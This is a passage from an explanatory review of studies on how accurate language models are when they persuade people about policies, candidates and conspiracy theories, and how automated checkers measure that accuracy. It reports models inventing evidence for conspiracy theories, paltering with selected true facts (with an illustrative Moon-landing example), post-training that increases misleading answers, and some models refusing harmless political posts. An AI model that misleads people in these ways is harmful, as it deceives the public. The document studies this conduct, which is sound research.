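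All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of the more accurate models in the experiments. GPT-4o was checking text from its own model family, so it might miss errors that it would also make. Web search should catch some of those. Nobody tested the ratings on messages from Grok-3 or the smallest open models, which scored much lower and may make other kinds of errors.

### Correlation, cut-offs and the false share

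Even a perfect correlation between two checkers' scores would not guarantee a correct estimate of the share of claims that are false. Correlation measures whether the checkers rank claims in the same order with similar gaps between them, so it doesn't change if one checker is consistently harsher. The estimated share can change, because it depends on how many claims score below a fixed cutoff. Hackenburg and colleagues count a claim as inaccurate if it scores 50 or below, while other researchers use a cutoff of under 40.

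If one checker scores ten claims at 95, 92, 90, 88, 85, 80, 70, 50, 45 and 20, and a second checker scores each claim 12 points lower, the correlation between their scores is 1.

| Cut-off for counting a claim as false | First checker | Second checker |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or below | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Under 40 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Lowering the cut-off reduces the first checker's false share from 30 to 10 percent without changing any scores. At the lower cut-off, the two checkers' false shares also differ by a factor of three, even though their scores are perfectly correlated. A checker that finds no evidence either way might well give a claim a score of 50, the middle of the scale, and a cut-off of "50 or below" then counts that unverifiable claim as inaccurate.

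Models with similar mean scores can differ in how many of their claims score low. In one experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, claims by the open model Llama-3.1-405B had a mean score of 73.3. In another, GPT-4.5's claims had a mean of 74.2. About 26 percent of Llama's claims scored 50 or below, compared with 19 percent of GPT-4.5's.

These percentages are averages over conversations, a choice that also affects the result. Suppose one conversation contains a single true claim and another contains nine claims, three of them false. The average over conversations is 17 percent false, while pooling all ten claims gives 30 percent. A model that makes more errors in its longer, denser conversations will look better when the percentages are averaged over conversations.

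Reporting agreement separately for true and false verdicts would say more about the false share than a correlation does. *Fact-check?* (2026), another study of Grok on X, reports its results this way, with Perplexity as the second checker. Where Perplexity could reach a verdict, it confirmed 149 of Grok's 177 "true" verdicts (84 percent) and 142 of its 178 "false" ones (80 percent). The study uses these rates to correct the share of posts that Grok called true:

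corrected true share = p × a_T + (1 − p) × (1 − a_F)

Here p is the share of claims that Grok rated true, a_T is the share of its "true" verdicts that Perplexity confirmed, and a_F is the same share for its "false" verdicts. If a checker with these rates rated 80 of 100 claims true and 20 false, about 67 of the 80 and about 4 of the 20 would be true, for a total of 71. The false share would be 29 percent instead of 20. The rates depend on the mix of claims, so a researcher would have to measure them again for each new kind of text. Perplexity can also be wrong, so it is a weaker standard than a panel of people.

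Automated checkers may also be better at recognising true claims than false ones. In *NewsBench*, the AI judge was much more reliable when it confirmed a claim than when it called one false. Senior fact-checkers reviewed over 200 claims that the judge had called false but the experts had accepted, and found that in 60 percent of these cases the judge was correct or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. About 85 percent of the judge's "false" labels were correct or defensible once the ones that the experts had agreed with from the start are included. An estimate of the share of false claims would probably be somewhat too high if it used the judge's labels, and somewhat too low if it used the experts' first labels.

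### Two verifiers and one set of answers

In their audit of Reddit Answers, Goyal and colleagues used two automated checkers to test the same 2,000 claims from the tool's answers against the comments. MiniCheck, a model other researchers had built to judge whether a text supports a claim, found no support for 28.8 percent of the claims. GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model instructed to do the same job, found none for 11.0 percent.

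Both verifiers rated the same 8.7 percent of claims unsupported, and at least one gave that rating to 31.1 percent. These figures imply that MiniCheck also rejected about four-fifths of the claims GPT-4o-mini rejected, while GPT-4o-mini accepted most of those that MiniCheck rejected. The verifiers seem to differ mainly in how strict they are. Their agreement was moderate when the evidence came from comments quoted in the answer (a kappa of 0.42) and close to chance when it came from comments that the tool had retrieved but not shown (0.09).

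MiniCheck's known error rate could explain much of the gap. On a standard benchmark, it has a balanced accuracy of 77.4 percent, the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims. If it were equally accurate on both kinds, it would wrongly reject about 23 of every 100 supported claims. A measured rate of 28.8 percent would then correspond to a real rate of about 11 percent, almost the same as GPT-4o-mini's. That match could easily be a coincidence, because nobody knows whether the errors are equal in both directions or whether Reddit comments are as easy to judge as the benchmark. Goyal and colleagues treat neither rate as precise and conclude that their data can't determine the true rate.

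The ranking of topics varied less between the two verifiers than the percentages did. Answers about finance had the highest unsupported rate with both, at 37.5 percent with MiniCheck and 13.5 percent with GPT-4o-mini. Automated ratings may therefore be good enough to show which topics or models are worse, even when the percentages are badly wrong.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ask what fraction of the claims in AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in Google's search results, are unsupported by the cited pages, and whether that fraction is linked to the quality of the pages. They point out that citing better pages would solve the problem only if good sources reliably led to supported claims. Two verifiers differed considerably over Reddit's answers, so any such fraction will depend partly on which verifier is used.

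Whether a source supports a claim doesn't determine whether the claim is true. For example, a summary can faithfully repeat a user's mistaken advice. This matters particularly for Reddit Answers, because its sources are comments that nobody has checked.

### Chatbots as fact-checkers

Many people already use chatbots to check claims, with mixed results. In a sample of posts from X, Renault and colleagues found that Grok's verdicts matched those of professional fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity's 57.7 percent, compared with 64.0 percent between professionals. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed directly rather than through X did better, and their agreement with the professionals was not significantly lower than that between professionals. In the larger set of posts that both chatbots had rated, their verdicts matched on 52.6 percent, while on 13.6 percent one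 rated the post true and the other rated it false.

In a larger test, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), DeVerna, Yang and colleagues gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact's archive and asked for PolitiFact's rating of each on its six-step scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the answers with macro F1. For each label, this measure combines how often the model was right when it used the label with the share of claims with that PolitiFact rating that the model identified, then averages the results over the six labels. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would get about 0.17 at best.

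Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 without outside help. Letting them reason at length before answering added only 0.06 on average. Web search moderately improved the scores of OpenAI's models, which often found PolitiFact's own articles, but Google's models struggled to find useful pages. Scores improved most when the researchers supplied summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles from a database they had built. The best combination reached 0.90, up from 0.27 without the summaries.

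The low scores understate how well the models would do in most practical uses. Calling a "Half True" claim "Mostly True" counts as an error, and human fact-checkers often differ by that much. The high score is too flattering because the summaries came from the same organisation whose ratings the models had to predict, so the task was partly to find the right article and report its conclusion. That is a useful ability, and DeVerna and colleagues conclude that access to the right information matters more than how a model reasons. But it is weak evidence of how well a model would judge a claim that nobody has investigated.

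Common falsehoods are the easiest for such a system to catch, because many of them already have a published fact-check. If a model repeated the flu vaccine claim, a checker with a good database could probably find an article on it. A falsehood that the model invented has no such article, so the checker has to rely on related evidence or treat the lack of evidence as a reason for doubt. Unless researchers test their checkers separately on new claims, they can't tell whether a low share of claims rated false means that the model invents little or that the checker misses much of what it invents.

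## Accuracy when models argue for policies and candidates

The largest set of accuracy ratings for political arguments comes from experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which 19 models tried to persuade British adults. The models were fairly accurate overall, with 81 percent of their claims scoring above 50 out of 100. But the models and instructions that persuaded people most tended to produce the least accurate claims.

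### The British experiments

The three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and had 76,977 participants, of whom 42,357 were different people because some took part more than once. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued for it, and then rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues and were balanced between liberal and conservative positions. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

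Each model also received one of eight instructions, chosen at random. One was to tell stories, another was to appeal to the person's moral values, and the most basic was to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to present facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction.

Accuracy varied widely between models. Among the open models, which the team had trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones were reliably more accurate. Among commercial models, size predicted accuracy poorly. In the second experiment, more than 30 percent of GPT-4.5's claims scored 50 or below, about the same as for Llama-3.1-8B, a far smaller model. GPT-3.5, released more than two years before GPT-4.5, did about 13 points better than both.

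Post-training probably explains part of this. The team tested two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which they treat as differing only in post-training. The newer version moved opinion by 3.5 points more, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

### What happens when a model is asked for facts

Instructing models to use facts and evidence made them less accurate. The table shows results from the third experiment. Each cell gives the average under the other seven instructions, followed by the result under the facts instruction.

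| Model | Claims per conversation | Share scoring above 50 | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

GPT-4.5 was also tested in the second experiment, where its share of accurate claims fell from 70 to 56 percent. The older GPT-4o was in both experiments too, and both models scored lower in the second. For the same model and type of instruction, accuracy differed between experiments by about 8 to 16 points, even though the issues came from the same list. A model's accuracy in one experiment is therefore only a rough guide to its accuracy elsewhere, and comparisons between models are more reliable within a single experiment.

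The figures in the table also allow a rough estimate of how accurate the extra claims were, assuming that a model under the facts instruction makes the claims it would have made anyway and then adds more. On that assumption, the models that added more claims had less accurate additions. About 80 percent of the older GPT-4o's 8 extra claims would be accurate, compared with about 65 percent of GPT-4.5's 14, 55 percent of the newer GPT-4o's 18, and 30 percent of Grok-3's 22.

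A plausible explanation is that a model uses well-known facts first and then turns to details its training text rarely mentions. Kalai and colleagues' proof suggests that models are especially likely to guess about such details. The instruction may also lead the model to give more exact figures, which are easier to get wrong than general statements. Nobody has tested either explanation on these conversations.

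Grok-3's claims scored 46 on average under the facts instruction, although 45 percent of them scored above 50. If those claims averaged 80, the rest must have averaged about 19, far below the 50 that the checker gave claims it couldn't settle. Unsettled claims therefore can't explain most of Grok-3's result. The checker rated most of the low-scoring claims as wrong rather than uncertain, though the team had validated it only on messages from GPT-4o.

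### The number of inaccurate claims

The number of false claims a person hears depends on how many claims the model makes, as well as the share that are false. To estimate the effect of combining the most persuasive features, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, based on the language model, its instructions, its training and whether it had information about the participant. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They contained an average of 22.5 checkable claims, of which 30.0 percent were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6, of which 16.0 percent were inaccurate.

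most persuasive conversations: 22.5 × 0.300 ≈ 6.8 inaccurate claims

average conversation: 5.6 × 0.160 ≈ 0.9 inaccurate claims

Hackenburg and colleagues' July 2025 preprint gives slightly different figures of 22.1 claims, with 29.7 percent (about 6.6) inaccurate.

The number of inaccurate claims rose more than sevenfold, although the inaccurate share less than doubled. If the share had stayed at 16 percent, 22.5 claims would have included 3.6 inaccurate ones. About half of the increase therefore came from the model making more claims, and the other half from lower accuracy. This is approximate because it multiplies two averages. The true numbers would be higher if the longer conversations within each group were also less accurate.

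The number of accurate claims rose as well, from about 5 to about 16. Someone in one of these conversations also heard nearly seven inaccurate claims, and would have had to check all 22 to know which were true. A campaign that held 10,000 such conversations would make about 68,000 inaccurate claims, compared with about 9,000 in the same number of average conversations.

The most effective instruction asked for facts and evidence, so a campaign could use it in good faith and still spread a large amount of misinformation. The ratings don't distinguish common falsehoods from invented ones, so we can't tell how many of the false claims voters might already have heard.

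### Candidates in three elections

The British experiments were about policies, but Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, studied arguments for candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, they had 2,306 Americans talk to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. In 2025 they ran similar experiments on the Canadian federal election, where the model argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and on the Polish presidential election, where it argued for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki.

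The researchers told the models to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and never permitted them to be inaccurate. Each conversation had three rounds. In the United States, the conversations moved people's preference between the candidates by roughly 3 points on a 100-point scale. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where about 10 percent of people who did not initially support the model's candidate switched to that candidate.

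The team used Perplexity to check the models' claims. In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when arguing for the right-wing candidate. The team also had 12 different models write opening messages for both American candidates, a check described in the referees' reports and the team's replies, which *Nature* published with the paper. Accuracy varied a lot between models, but the pro-Trump messages were consistently less accurate than the pro-Harris ones.

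The two sides of a debate don't always differ in this way. In an experiment with 501 participants, the team also had models argue for and against a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. The models gave accurate information on both sides, according to Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, two of the referees.

### Why claims for right-wing candidates scored lower

Differences in topic are unlikely to explain the American result. Participants chose the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them, and the model was randomly assigned a candidate to support, so the pro-Harris and pro-Trump models should have discussed similar topics on average.

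A biased checker could produce a gap even if both sides' claims were equally accurate. Perplexity relies on a language model and on the web pages it finds, and either could be biased. Lin and colleagues guarded against this by also having a politically balanced group of people assess the claims, which Nai and Vargiu counted among the strengths of the study. A balanced group makes a one-sided result less likely, but its members still have to decide which statements are factual and how much context a fair statement needs.

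Two examples in the team's replies show how difficult that can be. In one conversation, the model said that Trump's tax reforms and focus on jobs had led to substantial economic growth, and that this showed his competence. Perplexity rated this inaccurate because it left out that much of the growth continued a trend from Barack Obama's presidency. In another, the model said that Harris had shown an "unwavering commitment" to issues such as healthcare and immigration reform. Perplexity rated this claim inaccurate because she had changed her position on several of them.

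The Harris claim conflicts with her record. The Trump claim is closer to a misleading truth, because the checker faulted it mainly for leaving out context. A checker that required such context more often from one side would find more inaccuracies on that side. One referee asked whether a statement that Trump had managed the pandemic well should count as factual. Claims about a candidate's character often mix facts with opinions, so a gap based on them is less convincing than one based on dates, figures or votes.

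The gap may also come from the models' training text. If published arguments for right-wing candidates contain more falsehoods, a model that imitates them will repeat more falsehoods. That would fit the results from 12 models and three countries, because developers train their models on much of the same web text. Alternatively, the models may have seen fewer well-documented arguments for these candidates and guessed when they lacked facts. Sorting the inaccurate claims by origin would help to decide between these explanations, because most would be common falsehoods under the first and invented ones under the second.

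The gap may also be related to which party was in government. Harris was vice-president, Carney was prime minister, and Trzaskowski belonged to the party that led Poland's government, while their opponents were all challengers. A model arguing for a challenger may rely more on attacks on the government's record, which are easy to exaggerate. Because all three elections had the same pattern, we can't tell from them whether the gap comes from this or from the candidates' political side.

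Several of these explanations could be true at once. The results are good evidence that language models and automated checkers, used together, produce lower accuracy ratings when the models argue for right-wing candidates, but weaker evidence about how much of the difference comes from the accuracy of the claims themselves.

### Whether false claims persuade people

Persuasive conversations contained more inaccurate claims, but the inaccuracies may not have caused the persuasion and might only accompany a large number of claims. The British experiments tested this directly by telling one model, Llama-3.1-405B, to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 points higher than when it was given the ordinary instruction to use facts. Its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

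This was a weak test, because the model barely followed the instruction. If each conversation contains 20 claims, 2.5 points is one more inaccurate claim every two conversations. At that rate, even a very effective falsehood would have changed the average little.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared all their combinations of models and instructions in the British experiments, and found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they had accounted for the total number of claims. In the third experiment, Grok-3 made about 19 inaccurate claims per conversation under the facts instruction and GPT-4.5 made about 6, but GPT-4.5 changed opinions more. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison shows only that more inaccurate claims don't always mean more persuasion.

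Training had mixed effects on accuracy. The team trained a separate program to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the open Llama models send that one. This raised the models' persuasive effect by 2.3 points but lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training the same models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations raised the accurate share by 4.9 points and left persuasion almost unchanged.

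The election experiments also give no sign that inaccuracy makes models more persuasive. Lin and colleagues found no association between accuracy and persuasion, and the pro-Trump model was less accurate than the pro-Harris one but no more persuasive. American conversations about policy were both more accurate and more persuasive than those about the candidates' personal qualities. But the researchers didn't vary accuracy at random, so other differences between the conversations could hide an effect. A referee suggested deliberately adding or removing misinformation, which the team left to future research.

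In experiments in Canada and Poland, models told to avoid facts and evidence were much less persuasive. One referee objected that the instruction also banned rational argument and critical thinking, and called it "extremely lobotomizing". Some of the drop in persuasiveness may therefore have come from losing the reasoning rather than the facts.

Together, these results suggest that factual-sounding statements persuade people, and that false ones are not especially persuasive. A campaign therefore gains little by telling its model to lie, which is reassuring, but if false claims persuade as well as true ones, the campaign also loses little by not checking its model's claims.

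### Comparison with expert human persuaders

Human campaigners get facts wrong too, so the models' error rates need a human comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides one from experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. People from Britain discussed one of ten policies by text with a human or a model, without being told which. The human persuaders were 132 ordinary survey participants, 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers. The six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, all had the facts instruction.

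The models were more persuasive than every group, leading the ordinary participants by 8.2 points, the canvassers by 5.9 and the debaters, who included four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had helped choose the policies and had spent about eight paid hours preparing. When 43 of them returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, the models were still 4.1 points ahead.

The models also said far more. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost immediately, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. A conversation with a model contained about 37 checkable claims. Coaching raised the debaters' total by 1.6 claims, or 54 percent, which implies they made about 3 claims per conversation before coaching and between 4 and 5 after it.

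To test whether the models were more persuasive than the coached debaters because they wrote faster and at greater length, the team limited some of the models to about the debaters' speed and message length. The number of claims these models made fell to about 12 per conversation, and they were only as persuasive as the coached debaters. They still made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters, so the number of claims can't be the whole explanation.

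Hackenburg and colleagues report that some models were more accurate on average than the human groups and others were far less accurate. Even an equally accurate model would make many more false claims than a person, because it makes so many more claims. If 10 percent of claims were false for both, a model would make between 3 and 4 false claims per conversation, while an uncoached debater would make about one every three conversations. To make as few false claims as the debater, the model would need to get less than 1 percent of its claims wrong.

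### Why the total number of claims mattered more

The researchers then compared 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with models, to see what predicted persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation between groups (R² = 0.89). The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, accounting for 75 percent.

If listeners can't tell which claims are inaccurate, a model's persuasiveness should depend on how many claims it makes, not on how many are accurate. Suppose two models each make 30 claims, and 27 of the first model's claims are accurate but only 18 of the second's. If listeners treat all the claims alike, the two models will be equally persuasive, and the number of accurate claims would wrongly predict a large difference.

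The participants' ratings support this explanation. After each conversation, they rated how much they felt their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was also associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

The gap between 89 and 75 percent could also be partly due to measurement error. An automated checker rated each claim, and if it was too harsh on a particular model, that model's count of accurate claims would be too low. With only 13 groups, rating one or two models inaccurately could account for much of the difference.

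It is also unclear why making more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include one that matters to a particular person. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these possibilities. An experiment that held the number of claims constant and varied how many were false would show more directly whether accuracy matters to listeners.

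Most of the persuasive effect faded. The team contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, and among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. These figures measure opinions about the policies, not whether people still believed the false claims they had heard.

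## Accuracy when models are told to argue for conspiracy theories

In the policy and election experiments, models made false claims even though hardly anyone had asked for them, but someone who wants to mislead people can ask a model to make false claims. Costello and colleagues had found GPT-4 Turbo almost entirely accurate when it argued against conspiracy theories. They then ran four experiments, published in January 2026 and revised that July, in which a model argued either for or against a conspiracy theory. Most of the models made many more false claims when arguing for the theory, and were about as persuasive as when arguing against it.

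### One model on both sides

The experiments had 3,996 American participants. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as one on the Kennedy assassination or the 9/11 attacks, and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued, so the results don't cover firm believers or firm sceptics. The participants then exchanged messages, typically for five to ten minutes, with a model that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. Afterwards they rated the theory again.

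In three of the four experiments, the model was allowed to invent evidence for whichever side it argued. The shares of false claims in those experiments therefore measure what a model does when its user allows it to lie, not how often it makes mistakes.

Perplexity scored the claims that supported the model's assigned side. The team counted claims that scored under 40 as false, while the British experiments used a cut-off of 50.

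When the standard version of GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory, 22.8 percent of its claims were false and belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points. When it argued against one, 4.5 percent were false and belief fell by 12.9 points. The false share was therefore about five times as high when it argued for a theory, with almost no difference in persuasion. In a version of GPT-4o without the usual safeguards, 26.5 percent of claims were false when it argued for a theory and 11.8 percent when it argued against one, again with no detectable difference in persuasion. The standard safeguards evidently did little to keep GPT-4o from inventing evidence for a conspiracy theory.

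GPT-4o was allowed to lie on both sides but lied much less when arguing against the conspiracy theories, probably because it could draw on published rebuttals.

The equal effects may owe something to the choice of participants. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with one right answer. The participants then discussed some of the questions with an adviser, usually a model, who argued for an assigned answer that could be right or wrong. Among people who had started out disagreeing, the models won over 81 percent when arguing for the right answer and 71 percent when arguing for the wrong one. (These figures leave out discussions in which the adviser's earlier record could have affected the result.)

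That advantage for the truth depended on how confident people were in their first answer. Jones and colleagues estimate it at about 1 percentage point for someone 50 percent confident and about 17 points for someone 90 percent confident. Nearly all of it came from people who were confident in a correct answer and so were hard to talk out of it. The conspiracy experiments included only people who were unsure, for whom these results would predict little or no advantage. Someone certain that astronauts landed on the Moon would probably be harder to persuade otherwise.

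### What the accuracy instruction changed

In the third experiment, the team told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a theory, the share of its claims that were false fell to 5.9 percent, and the increase in belief fell to 4.6 points. Its arguments against the theories worked as well as before.

The smaller gain has two causes. In 14.8 percent of the conversations, the model didn't really argue for the theory. The researchers read 60 of these and found that it often began laying out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in such conversations. In the others, the model did as it was told but was less persuasive. The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much less, with g as the average gain in the conversations where it complied:

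4.6 = (0.852 × g) − (0.148 × 14.4), so g ≈ 7.9

That is a loss of about a third from the original 11.9 points. The team attributes the overall drop largely to the model's failure to comply. But by this arithmetic, which assumes the standard model always complies, weaker arguments account for nearly half of the drop.

The third experiment ran separately from the second, with participants who were about 11 years younger on average, and the team labels its results exploratory. The smaller gain is probably due more to the instruction than to the difference in participants, because the younger group responded to arguments against the theories just as earlier participants had.

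A propagandist would leave such an instruction out, so it is more useful to developers, who could train a model to behave as if the instruction were always there.

### Newer models and refusals

In the fourth experiment, the team used four of the most capable models of early 2026 with their normal safeguards, and again allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the team told them to argue for a conspiracy theory.

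| Model | Argued for the theory as told | False share of claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the conspiracy theory in 62.5 percent of the conversations and declined outright in another 15.6 percent. Because it seldom did the task, its share of false claims is not comparable with the other models' shares. It might have made many more false claims if it had complied every time.

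The other three had far higher false shares than GPT-4o. They may follow instructions more closely, including the permission to make things up. The four newer models also wrote more, averaging about 2,580 words per conversation, roughly twice as many as GPT-4o. The puzzle experiments show a similar change between two models. GPT-4.5 gave up the wrong answer it was supposed to defend in 4.6 percent of conversations, while GPT-5 never did on the same questions. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both come from OpenAI, so unless the company changed its training between the two, the refusals in the conspiracy experiment probably have more to do with the subject than with a general reluctance to argue for falsehoods.

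Inventing more evidence didn't make the models more persuasive. The share of claims that were false was less than half as large for Claude as for Gemini, but Claude increased belief in the conspiracy theories more. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, though the British experiments also provided no evidence that inaccurate claims persuade better than accurate ones.

Models' refusals vary with the subject. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would try to persuade people on harmful subjects such as radicalisation. GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. But Claude Opus 4.6 argued for conspiracy theories 97 percent of the time when asked, so Anthropic's safeguards seem to depend more on how dangerous a subject looks than on whether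 the claim is true.

Later models have been tested on different tasks. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models by asking them to write social media posts supporting claims from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. It excluded claims that an automated fact-check had rated true. Claude Opus 5 repeated the claim at full strength or made it worse in 13.2 percent of its answers, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.5 percent and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 63.8 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol never made a claim worse, and it toned the claim down in another 35.4 percent of its answers.

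In this test, Anthropic's model was more resistant than OpenAI's, whereas in the conspiracy experiment OpenAI's was more resistant. Because the two tests used different models and tasks, we can't tell whether the companies changed their safeguards or whether the safeguards work differently for the two kinds of request. A newer model also isn't always more resistant. The previous Claude Opus, version 4.8, had passed along only about 3 percent of the claims. Some of the more resistant models also declined to write harmless political posts, so part of their good record comes from avoiding politics.

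Models refuse some requests for misleading arguments, but they seem to refuse about as often when the argument targets a false claim as when it targets a true one. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked four models for replies that dodge a claim, for example by attacking the person who made it or changing the subject. GPT-5.5 refused 52.8 percent of the requests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 47.3 percent and Grok 4.3 refused 0.1 percent. Across the four models, the refusal rate was 27.1 percent when the claim was true and 25.5 percent when it was false, even though helping someone dodge a true claim does more to mislead.

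Models refused even less often when the falsehood was new. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) asked ten models to write a post supporting a fabricated claim. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 of 540 times, Claude Opus 5 refused 3 times, and the other eight models, including GPT-5.5, never refused.

Claude Opus 5 resisted most of the state-linked claims but hardly ever refused a fabricated one. The measures differ, since the first counts a corrected or toned-down post as resistance while the second counts only an explicit refusal. The fabricated claims may also have looked harmless. Another possible explanation is that models recognise common falsehoods because their training text contains rebuttals, whereas an invented falsehood looks like any other unfamiliar statement. If this is part of the explanation, refusals protect people better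 against falsehoods that are already circulating than against new ones.

### True claims and a false conclusion

Even under the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o made some people believe a conspiracy theory more. In the quarter of conversations with the highest average accuracy scores, belief rose by 11.5 points in the second experiment, compared with 11.9 overall, and by 5.1 points in the third, compared with 4.6 overall. Going by these figures, the most accurate conversations were about as persuasive as the average one.

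A model can do this by paltering. The following argument, written for illustration, uses only true statements but points to a false conclusion:

> The Soviet Union won the early rounds of the space race, and the American government badly wanted to reach the Moon first. The flag in the Apollo 11 pictures has ripples, although the Moon has no wind. The sky behind the astronauts is black and starless. NASA has since admitted that it probably erased its original tapes of the moonwalk.

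A checker who scored the argument's four sentences one at a time would find none of them false, yet a reader could easily conclude from them that NASA staged the Moon landing. The argument leaves out that a rod along the top held the flag out and that the fabric was creased from packing. It also leaves out that cameras set for brightly lit ground don't pick up stars, and that copies of the broadcast survive. It doesn't mention the rocks the astronauts brought back, which scientists in many countries have studied, or the reflectors they left, which observatories still aim lasers at.

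Suppose a reader takes such a list at face value. She starts with even odds that the moon landing was staged, and she thinks each of the four facts is twice as likely if it was. The facts then multiply her odds by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, which raises her belief from 50 to 94 percent. Her mistake is to treat the facts as a random sample. Any event that large leaves some odd-looking details, so a persuader who looks for four will find them whether or not NASA staged the landing. Once she takes this into account, the list should hardly change her belief.

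The researchers describe this as a gap between local truth (whether each claim is true) and global truth (whether the conclusion is true). The share of false claims measures only local truth, so a checker also has to judge the conclusion.

The results for the most accurate conversations need some caution because accuracy wasn't randomly assigned. Some conspiracy theories have more evidence behind them than others, and a model arguing for a better-supported one can be both accurate and persuasive. The theories that participants named included a laboratory origin for COVID-19, which investigators have neither confirmed nor ruled out. A model that uses accurate claims to raise someone's belief in that theory hasn't necessarily misled them.

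The two kinds of comparison also seem to conflict. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made its arguments about a third less persuasive, but within each experiment the more accurate conversations were about as persuasive as the rest. The instruction may have changed more than the accuracy of the model's claims, for instance by making it hedge or mention opposing evidence. A model that gives both sides is no longer paltering (misleading people with true statements), which could explain why it persuades less.

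Post-training can make paltering more harmful even when nobody asks a model to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after training with human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. It measured how good people's decisions were after they talked to an assistant, and estimated how much each of four habits made those decisions worse. Before the training, paltering and unverified claims did about equal harm. After it, the estimated harm from paltering nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale, making it the most harmful of the four.

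### How often persuaders mislead without lying

In the puzzle experiments, however, pure paltering (misleading people without saying anything false) was rare. Jones and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label 3,563 conversations for false statements and for misleading ones, which were technically true but encouraged the wrong answer. Only 51 conversations, or 1.4 percent, contained misleading statements but no false ones.

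True but misleading statements appeared in 37 percent of the conversations with models and 25 percent of those with human persuaders. These percentages imply that about 96 percent of the conversations with a misleading statement also contained a false one. When models argued for a wrong answer, 94 percent of their conversations contained a false statement and 68 percent a misleading one. For right answers, the figures were 7 and 5 percent.

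In the experiment that compared people with GPT-5, human advisers made false statements in 35 percent of the conversations in which they argued for a right answer, compared with 4.8 percent for the model. GPT-5's errors were mostly wrong details in sound arguments. For example, it gave Mount Everest almost four times its real height when discussing whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to that size. Human advisers sometimes invented facts, such as that Everest "isn't even a mile tall".

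The task made pure paltering, or misleading with only true statements, unlikely. The models had explicit permission to state falsehoods, so they had no reason to restrict themselves to true statements. The questions were also probability puzzles with one right answer, and it is hard to defend a wrong answer to such a puzzle without a false step. Someone arguing for a conspiracy theory about the Kennedy assassination, by contrast, can choose from decades of odd but real details. The 1.4 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about a model that has to avoid false statements while arguing for a conspiracy theory, as GPT-4o did under the accuracy instruction.

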